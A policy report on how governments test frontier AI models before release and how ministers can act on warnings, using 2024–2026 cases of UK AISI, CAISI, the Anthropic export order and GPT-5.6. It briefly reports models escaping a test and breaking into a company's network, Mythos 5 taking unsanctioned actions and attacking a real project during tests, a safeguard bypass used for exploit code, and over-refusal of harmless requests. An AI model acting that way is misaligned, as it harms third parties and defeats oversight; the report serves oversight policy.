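Both problems shrink if the institute decides before testing which results must go to ministers. For example, it could be required to tell a minister within two days when a model completes a whole test that no earlier model has completed. Mythos Preview would have triggered this rule by finishing the 32-step attack. A rule that counted single challenges would have raised a false alarm about OpenAI's o1, which solved three that earlier models had not but otherwise performed about as well as they did. The institute should publish the rule, or at least give it to a parliamentary committee in private, so that someone can later check whether officials followed it.

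### A one-page warning

A minister reading a test report needs above all to know when to decide. That day comes before the release, by as long as the measure takes:

latest decision day = release day − response time

In the invented example below, the institute got access on 1 March and the developer plans to release the model on 31 March. The institute sends its ten-day findings on 12 March and expects to report in full on 18 March. In the example, guidance takes 16 days, as New Zealand's first guidance did, and a letter takes eight, as the British ministers' letter did in April. To finish before launch, work has to start by 15 March on the guidance and by 23 March on the letter, so the minister has to decide on the guidance by 14 March and on the letter by 22 March.

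| Heading | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| To | The minister for AI. Copies to the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Centre. |
| Finding | The model took over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts. No released model has done this. |
| Source | Our own tests. The developer also reports serious flaws in common software, which we have not checked. |
| Confidence | High that this version can attack a small, undefended network: two testers read the successful runs and found no cheating. Low for well-defended networks, which we did not test. |
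| Release date | 31 March, to selected companies. The developer could move it forward and has promised to tell us within a day if it does. |
| Decisions needed | By 14 March: ask the cyber centre to start drafting guidance. By 22 March: approve a letter to operators of essential services. |
| Cost of waiting | Each day after 14 March puts the guidance a day past the launch. You can wait for our full results before deciding on the letter. |
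| Cost of acting now | Some staff time. We can drop the guidance if the full results do not hold up. |
| Who may be told | Operators may have the finding and the advice, without the name of the model. |
| Next update | 18 March, or at once if the release date changes. |

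## Use the remaining days before release

Ministers can respond to a warning in six ways, from asking the developer to fix the problem to forbidding the release. The times in the table come from British and American cases in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Legal basis in the US | Legal basis in the UK | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a fix | None needed | None needed | One business day to about two weeks | Stricter safeguards block more harmless requests |
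| Warn exposed sectors | None needed for advice | None needed for advice | 8 days for a letter, 16 for first guidance | False alarms |
| Give defenders first use | Executive Order 14409, if the developer agrees | None; the developer has to agree, and Washington may object | About a day to two weeks | Somebody has to choose the defenders |
| Ask for a restricted release | Request only | Request only | About a day | Most customers wait |
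| Ask for delay | Request only | Request only | At once, if the developer agrees | Everyone waits, including defenders |
| Forbid release | No general power; export controls can bar foreign nationals | No general power | Hours to impose, 18 days to lift | Lost trust in the supply of models |

Giving defenders first use means letting organisations that protect important systems use the model to search those systems for flaws before attackers can get it. Besides its arrangement for trusted partners, the US order directs CISA to help operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" obtain security tools, according to the Federal Register. These tools can include covered frontier models, but no developer has to supply one. A rural hospital without security staff would also need somebody to run the model.

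The British government can do little before a release beyond making requests. In January 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how the government could delay or prohibit a model that UK AISI judged likely to help people make weapons of mass destruction. In his answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he named no power to do either. He pointed to laws on chemical and biological dangers and to the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector. Even if the Act stopped a ministry from buying the model, an attacker could still use it against the ministry.

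In March, Narayan maintained that UK AISI needed no more statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). Parliament can pass an emergency law in days, but the government would then have to enforce it against a company that launches from California. The government's legislative programme in May contained no AI bill, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). By September, ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

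### The order against Anthropic

The US government used its heaviest measure in June 2026, against models already on sale. Two weeks later it tried a lighter one on OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders | |
| 12 June | Receives the order and withdraws both models | |
| 24 June | | Chief executive Sam Altman discusses GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
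| 25 June | | News emerges that the White House has asked for a limited release |
| 26 June | Gets approval to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations | Gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Announces that the government has lifted the controls | |
| 1 July | Restores Fable 5 | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

Mitchell reported that Lutnick's letter required a licence to supply either Anthropic model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

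The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

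This power is a poor substitute for the power to stop a release, because it depends on the customer's nationality. American customers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified nationality could keep selling its model to Americans, including any who wanted to use it to attack an American hospital.

An administration official told reporters that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The voluntary system therefore did not bind Anthropic, and officials turned to a law outside it. The date of the request is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic still had time to hold back the launch.

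The order did lead to a repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block this technique, and it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

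The repair probably removed very little danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. A government using this scale would have asked for a fix and left the model on sale.

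The official had also said the ban was meant to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which he thought might take a few weeks. Anthropic's account of how the ban ended describes changes to the model and does not mention government systems. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were meant to use it. Quartz (2026) reported that roughly 100 organisations got it back two weeks later. They could presumably use the older Mythos Preview in the meantime, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

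### The restriction on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The public learned of the request the day before the launch, so officials may have used most of the month before deciding what to ask for.

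OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The company called cooperation the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

Mitchell reported that during the preview, CAISI tested the model further and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. General release came 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but he did not list them. The restriction may have come too late to keep the model inside OpenAI. On launch day, the head of another AI company, MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months".

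A White House official denied that the administration had approved the launch, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, because the June order does not create a licence. But OpenAI gave up its planned open launch two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market. OpenAI may have agreed with the security concern, feared a similar order, or both. Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's compliance suggest that developers comply with a request when they expect something worse to follow if they refuse, a threat that Britain's requests do not carry.

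### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order told the Treasury to set up. Companies and researchers can send it flaws they find with AI. Its staff check that the flaws are real, remove duplicates and rank the rest. They then report the flaws to the software's makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

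With a few days of early access, government testers could run the new model on widely used software and send the flaws it finds to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so that the software's makers could start on fixes before launch. But participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs without ordering them, according to SC Media. CISA can set patching deadlines only for federal agencies. Wiley Rein warned in September that AI may find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and that the law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing such information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

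CNBC reported on 17 July that Gold Eagle had a second role, deciding which organisations get new models. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' programmes for cyber defenders, now needed government approval. A White House official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

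CNBC's sources may have confused two parts of the same order. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes only the handling of flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse leaves the order's separate process for new models unchanged, and trusted partners belong to that process.

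The larger claim that officials influence who gets a model has better support. Axios reported that the government had approved OpenAI's first roughly 20 partners, although OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. In October, officials withheld 28 messages about partners. Those messages are hard to reconcile with the statement that the scope of a release is entirely up to the company.

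### Is a warning useful without a power to delay?

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but has no power to act if the developer declines. If the institute finds a danger ten days before launch and the company releases the model anyway, ministers will know about the danger but be unable to prevent it.

The usual reply is that defenders can use even a few days. The 2025 and 2026 cases give some evidence for both views:

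| Case | Extra time before general release | Who could use the model | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | None; testers found the flaws after release | Everyone | OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day of the report |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 63 days | About 200 organisations by early June | Partners could look for flaws and patch them; safeguards for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | About 20 companies at first | "Many changes", unspecified |
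| Fable 5 after the ban | 19 days off the market | Some US organisations, for the last five days with Mythos 5 | A classifier against one known technique |

Governments did not need the power to delay a release to get the product itself fixed. OpenAI acted fastest in the ChatGPT Agent case, where CAISI had only a voluntary agreement. Companies have their own reasons to fix a flaw that would embarrass them, so a precise technical report is often enough. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter without technical details, which is unlikely to have sped up its work.

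Protecting everyone else takes longer. If officials have 12 days of usable warning, as in the thirty-day example above, a 13-day restricted release gives them 25 days before the public gets the model. That is enough for guidance like Britain's "patch wave" advice, which took 24 days, but well short of the 43 days the median organisation needs to patch a flaw. Only the 63 days between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 would be longer than those 43 days. Anthropic chose that restriction itself. The partners came from more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

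The best test of the defenders' argument would be the number of flaws the partners fixed in those 63 days. In April, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were unpatched. Neither the White House's announcement of Gold Eagle nor Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 episode gives a later figure. The argument is plausible, since defenders had a strong tool and enough time, but nobody can check it without knowing how many flaws were fixed. A government that asks for a restricted release should require partners to report how many flaws they found and fixed, even if the details stay secret.

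Delay also hurts defenders. Five Democratic senators described one example in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because the American ones refused too many of its requests. David Sacks objected more broadly that restricting American models departs from the strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview, which is 6% to 11% of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail on cyber tasks. That is a modest loss for one launch, though repeated delays could add up.

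Sudden bans do more damage because customers cannot plan for them. The senators warned that companies and allies would turn to Chinese models if Washington could withdraw American ones without notice. Britain is especially exposed. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that the June order, together with attackers' growing use of AI, threatens the country's ability to protect essential services.

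A power to delay is therefore most useful when patching is the main response and the developer refuses to wait. It should be temporary and tied to a specific task. The order or request would state how many days the government wants, what officials and defenders will do in that time, and which result would end the delay early. The senators asked the administration for much of this, including its criteria for lifting restrictions and a way for companies to appeal. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. Anthropic, which has proposed such a power, wants the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

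### Favour and advantage

Early access to a strong model is valuable, so officials who help decide who gets it can use it to reward friends. The June order leaves the choice of trusted partners open, and DW reports that when some organisations got Mythos 5 back, the administration did not disclose how it had vetted them. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not, or a president delaying one company's model to help a competitor in which his family has invested.

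These cases are hypothetical, but the Anthropic order shows why people take them seriously. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken that suspicion because they show that officials were also worried about another company's model of similar strength. Some suspicion remains because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a compulsory order, though this may be because Anthropic had refused to pause.

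Officials could also use access to put pressure on allies. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models, and described such models as new instruments of American influence. A trade dispute could then affect how long a power company in an allied country waits for a defensive tool.

Early access can also tempt the testers' own government to keep secret the flaws it finds with a new model. The NSA, which decides whether a model is covered, also spies on foreign networks and can use unpatched flaws to do so. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models, but the terms are not public. People with advance knowledge of government decisions could also trade on it. The senators wrote that one Chinese AI company's shares roughly doubled after the June suspension, so anyone who knew of the suspension in advance could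 have profited, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

A government can reduce these risks before it receives a warning. It can publish its criteria for partners, give rejected organisations a reason, and have a second agency confirm each list. Officials with early access should not trade in shares of AI companies. They should send every flaw they find to the clearinghouse by a fixed deadline, unless a named minister signs an exception. A committee of the legislature can check the lists and exceptions in private.

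## Respond when access is withheld

Voluntary access failed in Britain in September 2026, when Anthropic launched a model that UK AISI had not tested. It then emerged that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US officials had examined them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October.

### The loss of access, September to November 2026

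On 1 September Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and was available only through trusted access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). For the time being, these programmes admitted only American organisations.

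The Financial Times reported about a week later that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American bodies had. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

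The government was milder in public. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Anthropic gave no reason for withholding access. The limit to American customers does not by itself explain the decision. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) pointed out that Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected US organisations, but UK AISI was allowed to test it.

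A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and one other person, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and a British official confirmed the report the next day. The request reportedly covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all gone on sale on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

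*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senior official gave two reasons. Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and it claimed the right to go first "because they're American companies". The official described this as standing policy for all new frontier models.

The second statement is hard to reconcile with what happened to GPT-6 Astra, unless US officials had finished with that model before UK AISI received it. The timing of the request is also unclear. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a summary of the British reports in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, dates the request to late September and describes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as its result. But Mythos 5.1 had launched on 1 September. Either the White House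 made the request several weeks before the press learned of it, or Anthropic withheld the model for its own reasons.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

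Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and longer if the institute would normally have received the model weeks before launch.

The best evidence that access returned is the system card for Anthropic's next model, released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card has a section on UK AISI's testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September model names the American non-profit METR as an outside tester but lists no such section in its table of contents. Developers normally publish the card at launch, so UK AISI probably had the November model beforehand. However, the section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it does not establish that UK AISI was able to run its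 cyber tests before launch.

| Model | First release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (same model as Fable 5.1) | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (same model as Fable 5.2) | 9 November | Probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Not publicly known |

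### ENISA's wait

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was worse off than UK AISI. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). ENISA began testing it in the second week of September after months of talks, The Next Web reported. US export controls in June account for less than three weeks of that delay.

By then Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's latest model, and ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The agency had waited about 13 weeks. If open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks in as little as four months, about three quarters of the time to prepare had passed before ENISA ran its first test.

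The European Commission holds the EU's legal powers over AI developers, so ENISA had to negotiate for access. A government that passes a law on access should therefore check that the law covers the agency that will do the testing, or that it requires the agency it does cover to pass the model on to the testers.

### Should the developer's own government go first?

The American case starts from a real danger. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American banks and power companies too, and it could leak from every extra organisation that holds it. If US agencies see the model first, they can begin fixing the flaws while very few people have it.

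UK AISI's own record gives this argument some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs during the institute's cyber tests in July. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. No American official is known to have cited the incident as a reason for the request, but it would be fair to ask any foreign tester about such incidents.

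There is also a political argument against giving foreign institutes access. According to Kommersant, Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like a foreign attempt to govern American technology. McBride called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

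The allies' main reply is that models are available across borders even when testing is restricted to one country. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, went on general sale the day Mythos 5.1 launched. Withholding Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI therefore left British officials knowing less about what lay behind Fable's safeguards, without keeping the underlying model away from attackers.

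Excluding the institute may also have made the American review worse. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. A second team with its own private tests can catch what the first misses. Both countries use much of the same software, so a flaw found in London would be repaired for American users as well.

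The companies may not be able to protect their own models, which weakens the argument that outside testing could cause leaks. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Giving one more careful tester access adds some risk, but probably not much.

When the United States tests first, an ally also loses far more time than the United States gains. Suppose a developer gives access 30 days before launch and the American tests take 14 days. If UK AISI can start only after those tests end, and needs 14 days for testing and four for reporting, ministers get the result two days after launch. If both institutes start together, ministers get it 12 days before launch.

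A short head start for the United States would meet its stated aim with much less delay for allies. If American testers got access four days before British testers, the British result would arrive eight days before launch, just enough time for ministers to send businesses a letter like the one in April. Washington's case for a few days' lead is reasonable, but it has a poor case for making allies wait until the whole review is over, because British testers can work while the United States secures its systems.

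### What a shut-out government can still learn, and when

The next table uses the same assumptions and allows the American government two days to pass on its results. The last row adds the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks.

| Source of information | When the full result arrives | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early access regained, by law or persuasion | 12 days before launch | The developer's, and in practice Washington's |
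| The American government's results | 10 days before launch | Washington's |
| Tests that start on the day of release | 18 days after launch | Nobody's, if the model is on general sale |
| Tests of the first comparable open-weight model | 138 to 228 days after launch | Nobody's |

### An agreement to receive another government's results

A government can sometimes get another country's test results sooner than it could produce its own. If Britain has to wait for the American tests to finish before running its own, ministers get an answer two days too late. A copy of the American report would give them ten days to act, which is enough time to write a letter but not guidance that takes 16 days. Relying on the report also means the institute never has to hold the model, which removes the worry about leaks.

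The British and American institutes have enough practice working together for such an exchange. They compared findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Testers in the United States already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so British staff could read and rerun much of their work.

The obvious weakness is that the results come from the government that withheld the model, and it could also withhold the results. CAISI's tests are also narrower than UK AISI's, and a score on the classified American benchmark might reach only a few cleared officials in London. The receiving government cannot check whether the testers gave the model enough computing power or noticed it cheating.

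An agreement to share test results should cover the version of the model, the token limits, the number of attempts and, where possible, the records of the runs, as well as the conclusion. The duty to share should also take effect automatically. For example, if the American government asks a developer to delay an ally's access, it would have to send that ally its first findings within ten days. Britain could offer its own findings in exchange, because its tests cover areas that the American ones do not.

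### A duty tied to the market

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the events of September by arguing that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Whether a country that has already lost access can regain it depends on how valuable its market is to those companies.

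There is some evidence that market rules influence developers. Anthropic engages outside evaluators as part of its compliance framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it uses their findings when deciding on launches. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can meet such a rule without involving any government institute.

A duty covering "models placed on the British market" would not cover Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not sell that version in Britain. The company could comply by handing over only Fable 5.1, the version with safeguards. A better clause would cover every version that shares its weights with a product on sale in the country, so that Britain could have asked for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1.

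However well it is drafted, a British law cannot settle a conflict with the US government. If British law required an American developer to hand over a model and a US export control forbade it, the company would have to break one law or leave the British market. It would almost certainly obey its own government. Customers would lose the product, and the institute would still not have the model. The duty is therefore more useful against a reluctant company than against one whose government has told it to refuse. In the second case, the law mainly gives ministers more leverage in negotiations.

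### Testing skill that developers want

Narayan has long argued that companies cooperate with UK AISI because it is good at its work. Anthropic's behaviour before September 2025 fits that view. That month, according to Ticong, the company said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, versions it never released, and internal security information. Anthropic also gave the testers early safeguards and the data behind them, and changed its defences because of what they found.

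The exchange continued despite the dispute. On 23 October AISI (2026) published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project during its tests, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Anthropic would probably not have done this if it had lost interest in the institute, although the incident was embarrassing enough that it may have felt obliged to respond.

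Yet this skill did not get UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Good testing persuades developers to grant access, but in September the developer may not have made the decision. Companies can also have their models tested elsewhere. METR tested Mythos 5.1, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn of growing competition from American non-profits and other public bodies. An institute too eager to please developers may also hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

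Expertise seems to help most when ministers use it to bargain with the other government. If The Telegraph is right, Narayan's lobbying restored access in 17 days, which a new law could not have done in a year. He could point to an institute with private tests, experienced staff and results that American officials had relied on. A country without a strong institute would have had a much weaker case, and should probably start with one field where it has rare expertise, such as the control systems of power grids.

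### Testing on the day of release

When a model goes on general sale, an institute can open an account and start testing it. It could have done this with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and with Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three weeks later. If it prepares its accounts, budget and tests as it would for early access, it loses only the testing time before launch.

Those results come too late to influence the launch, but they can still guide preparations for when anyone can download a similar model. If that happens four to seven months after launch, a report published 18 days after launch leaves 102 to 192 days to prepare, while the median organisation needs 43 days to patch a flaw.

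Release-day tests are good at measuring how well the safeguards hold, because testers have the same access as an ordinary attacker, but they are much worse at measuring what the model could do without those safeguards. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so its filters also block some harmless requests, and a cyber test would end in many refusals. An institute can partly get around this by buying access to two products. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security, which looks for flaws and suggests repairs for business customers, runs on Mythos 5.1 itself. With both, the institute can learn a good deal about how the model finds flaws, but less about how it exploits them.

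The institute should also tell the developer in advance which accounts it will use, since trying to get past safeguards can lead to a ban. Where a company lets outsiders apply for a less restricted version, the institute can apply too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications from organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. That route was closed to British applicants for Mythos 5.1, and it may close again if another model worries the US government.

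### Open-weight models as a guide

A government with no pre-deployment access can still test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can remove their safeguards, repeat a test as often as it likes and share the results with anyone.

A country without access to Mythos 5 could have learned roughly what the model could do by testing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months late. AISI found that the two performed about equally on its new cyber ranges, and neither completed the hardest one. But by November attackers could download a model with the same ability, so the test would have revealed a danger that already existed.

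A government that knows only that Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026 can add the lag of four to seven months and expect open-weight models to match it on cyber tasks between January and April 2027. It can start patching without having tested the model. The estimate could be wrong if an open-weight developer makes a sudden advance, and it does not cover biological weapons.

Some developers offer a model through their own service before they publish its weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so an institute could have gained up to several weeks by testing the hosted version first. The institute would have had to send its questions to a Chinese company's servers, which rules out private tests and anything secret. Public challenges would be safe to use, and a large rise in scores on them would justify having the full tests ready for the day the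 weights appear.

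## Measure how much notice was received, 2024 to 2026

AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, and the American institute had started doing so by that autumn. Neither publishes a record of when it receives each model, so readers have to work out how much notice the institutes got from system cards, ministers' answers and press reports.

The blogger miclchen has done part of this work in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects what system cards and testers' reports disclose about access times. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked some of it, so a government should check any date against the original documents before relying on it. The information on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from TIME, which got it from the company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026)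 describes some of the institute's work on Claude Opus 4.5.

### Fifteen launches

The table counts days of notice as the length of the testing window. "Not disclosed" means the source in the last column does not include that information.

| Model | First release | Institute | First access or stated length | Days of notice | Released version tested beforehand? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
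| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 Oct 2024 | UK AISI, CAISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | UK AISI, CAISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No, an early version | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | UK AISI | After release | 0 | No | TIME |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
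| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 22 Sep | 7 | No, an early snapshot | miclchen |
| Gemini 3 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Parallel Parliament |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI, CAISI | 13 Nov (UK); one week (US) | 11 (UK) | Unclear, a pre-release snapshot | miclchen; Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI, CAISI | Three working days (UK); one week (US) | At least 3 (UK), at least 7 (US) | Not disclosed | miclchen |
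| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The New York Times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | House of Lords |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 Jun 2026 | US government | About a month | About 30 at most | Not disclosed | Axios |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | 0 | No | The Next Web |
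| GPT-6 Astra | Early Sep 2026 | UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The Next Web |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | UK AISI, probably | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-Nov 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No public account |

For the fifteen launches, the table has 60 cells covering the institute, its access, the days of notice and the model version, and 28 of them are marked "not disclosed". Nine launches have no figure for the days of notice.

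The other six have a median of seven days, or five if the British figure is used for Opus 4.6. Testing and reporting take 18 days on the schedule used earlier, so only the GPT-5.6 window looks long enough. Axios reported that OpenAI had been "showing" that model to the government, so it is unclear whether officials could run it for the whole month.

These six launches are a poor guide to the other nine. The median for all fifteen would be above thirty days if every undisclosed window was longer than that, and close to zero if every one was a day or two. Three of the six figures come from Anthropic's own system cards, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic gives less notice than developers that publish nothing.

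No source clearly confirms that an institute tested the released version of a model before launch. The closest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI said in their report that they had tested a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results, but elsewhere in the report they identified the tested version as the one customers could use. They also gave two different release dates, 10 and 22 October.

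Which snapshot of a model an institute tests matters even when two snapshots look equally good overall. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that some snapshots did better on biological and chemical tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so it counted the highest score from any snapshot. An institute with one early snapshot cannot compare scores this way, and may get the snapshot that is weakest at hacking.

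### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" release

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said the company had published no safety report because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether UK AISI had been involved. A spokesperson later told TIME that Google had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

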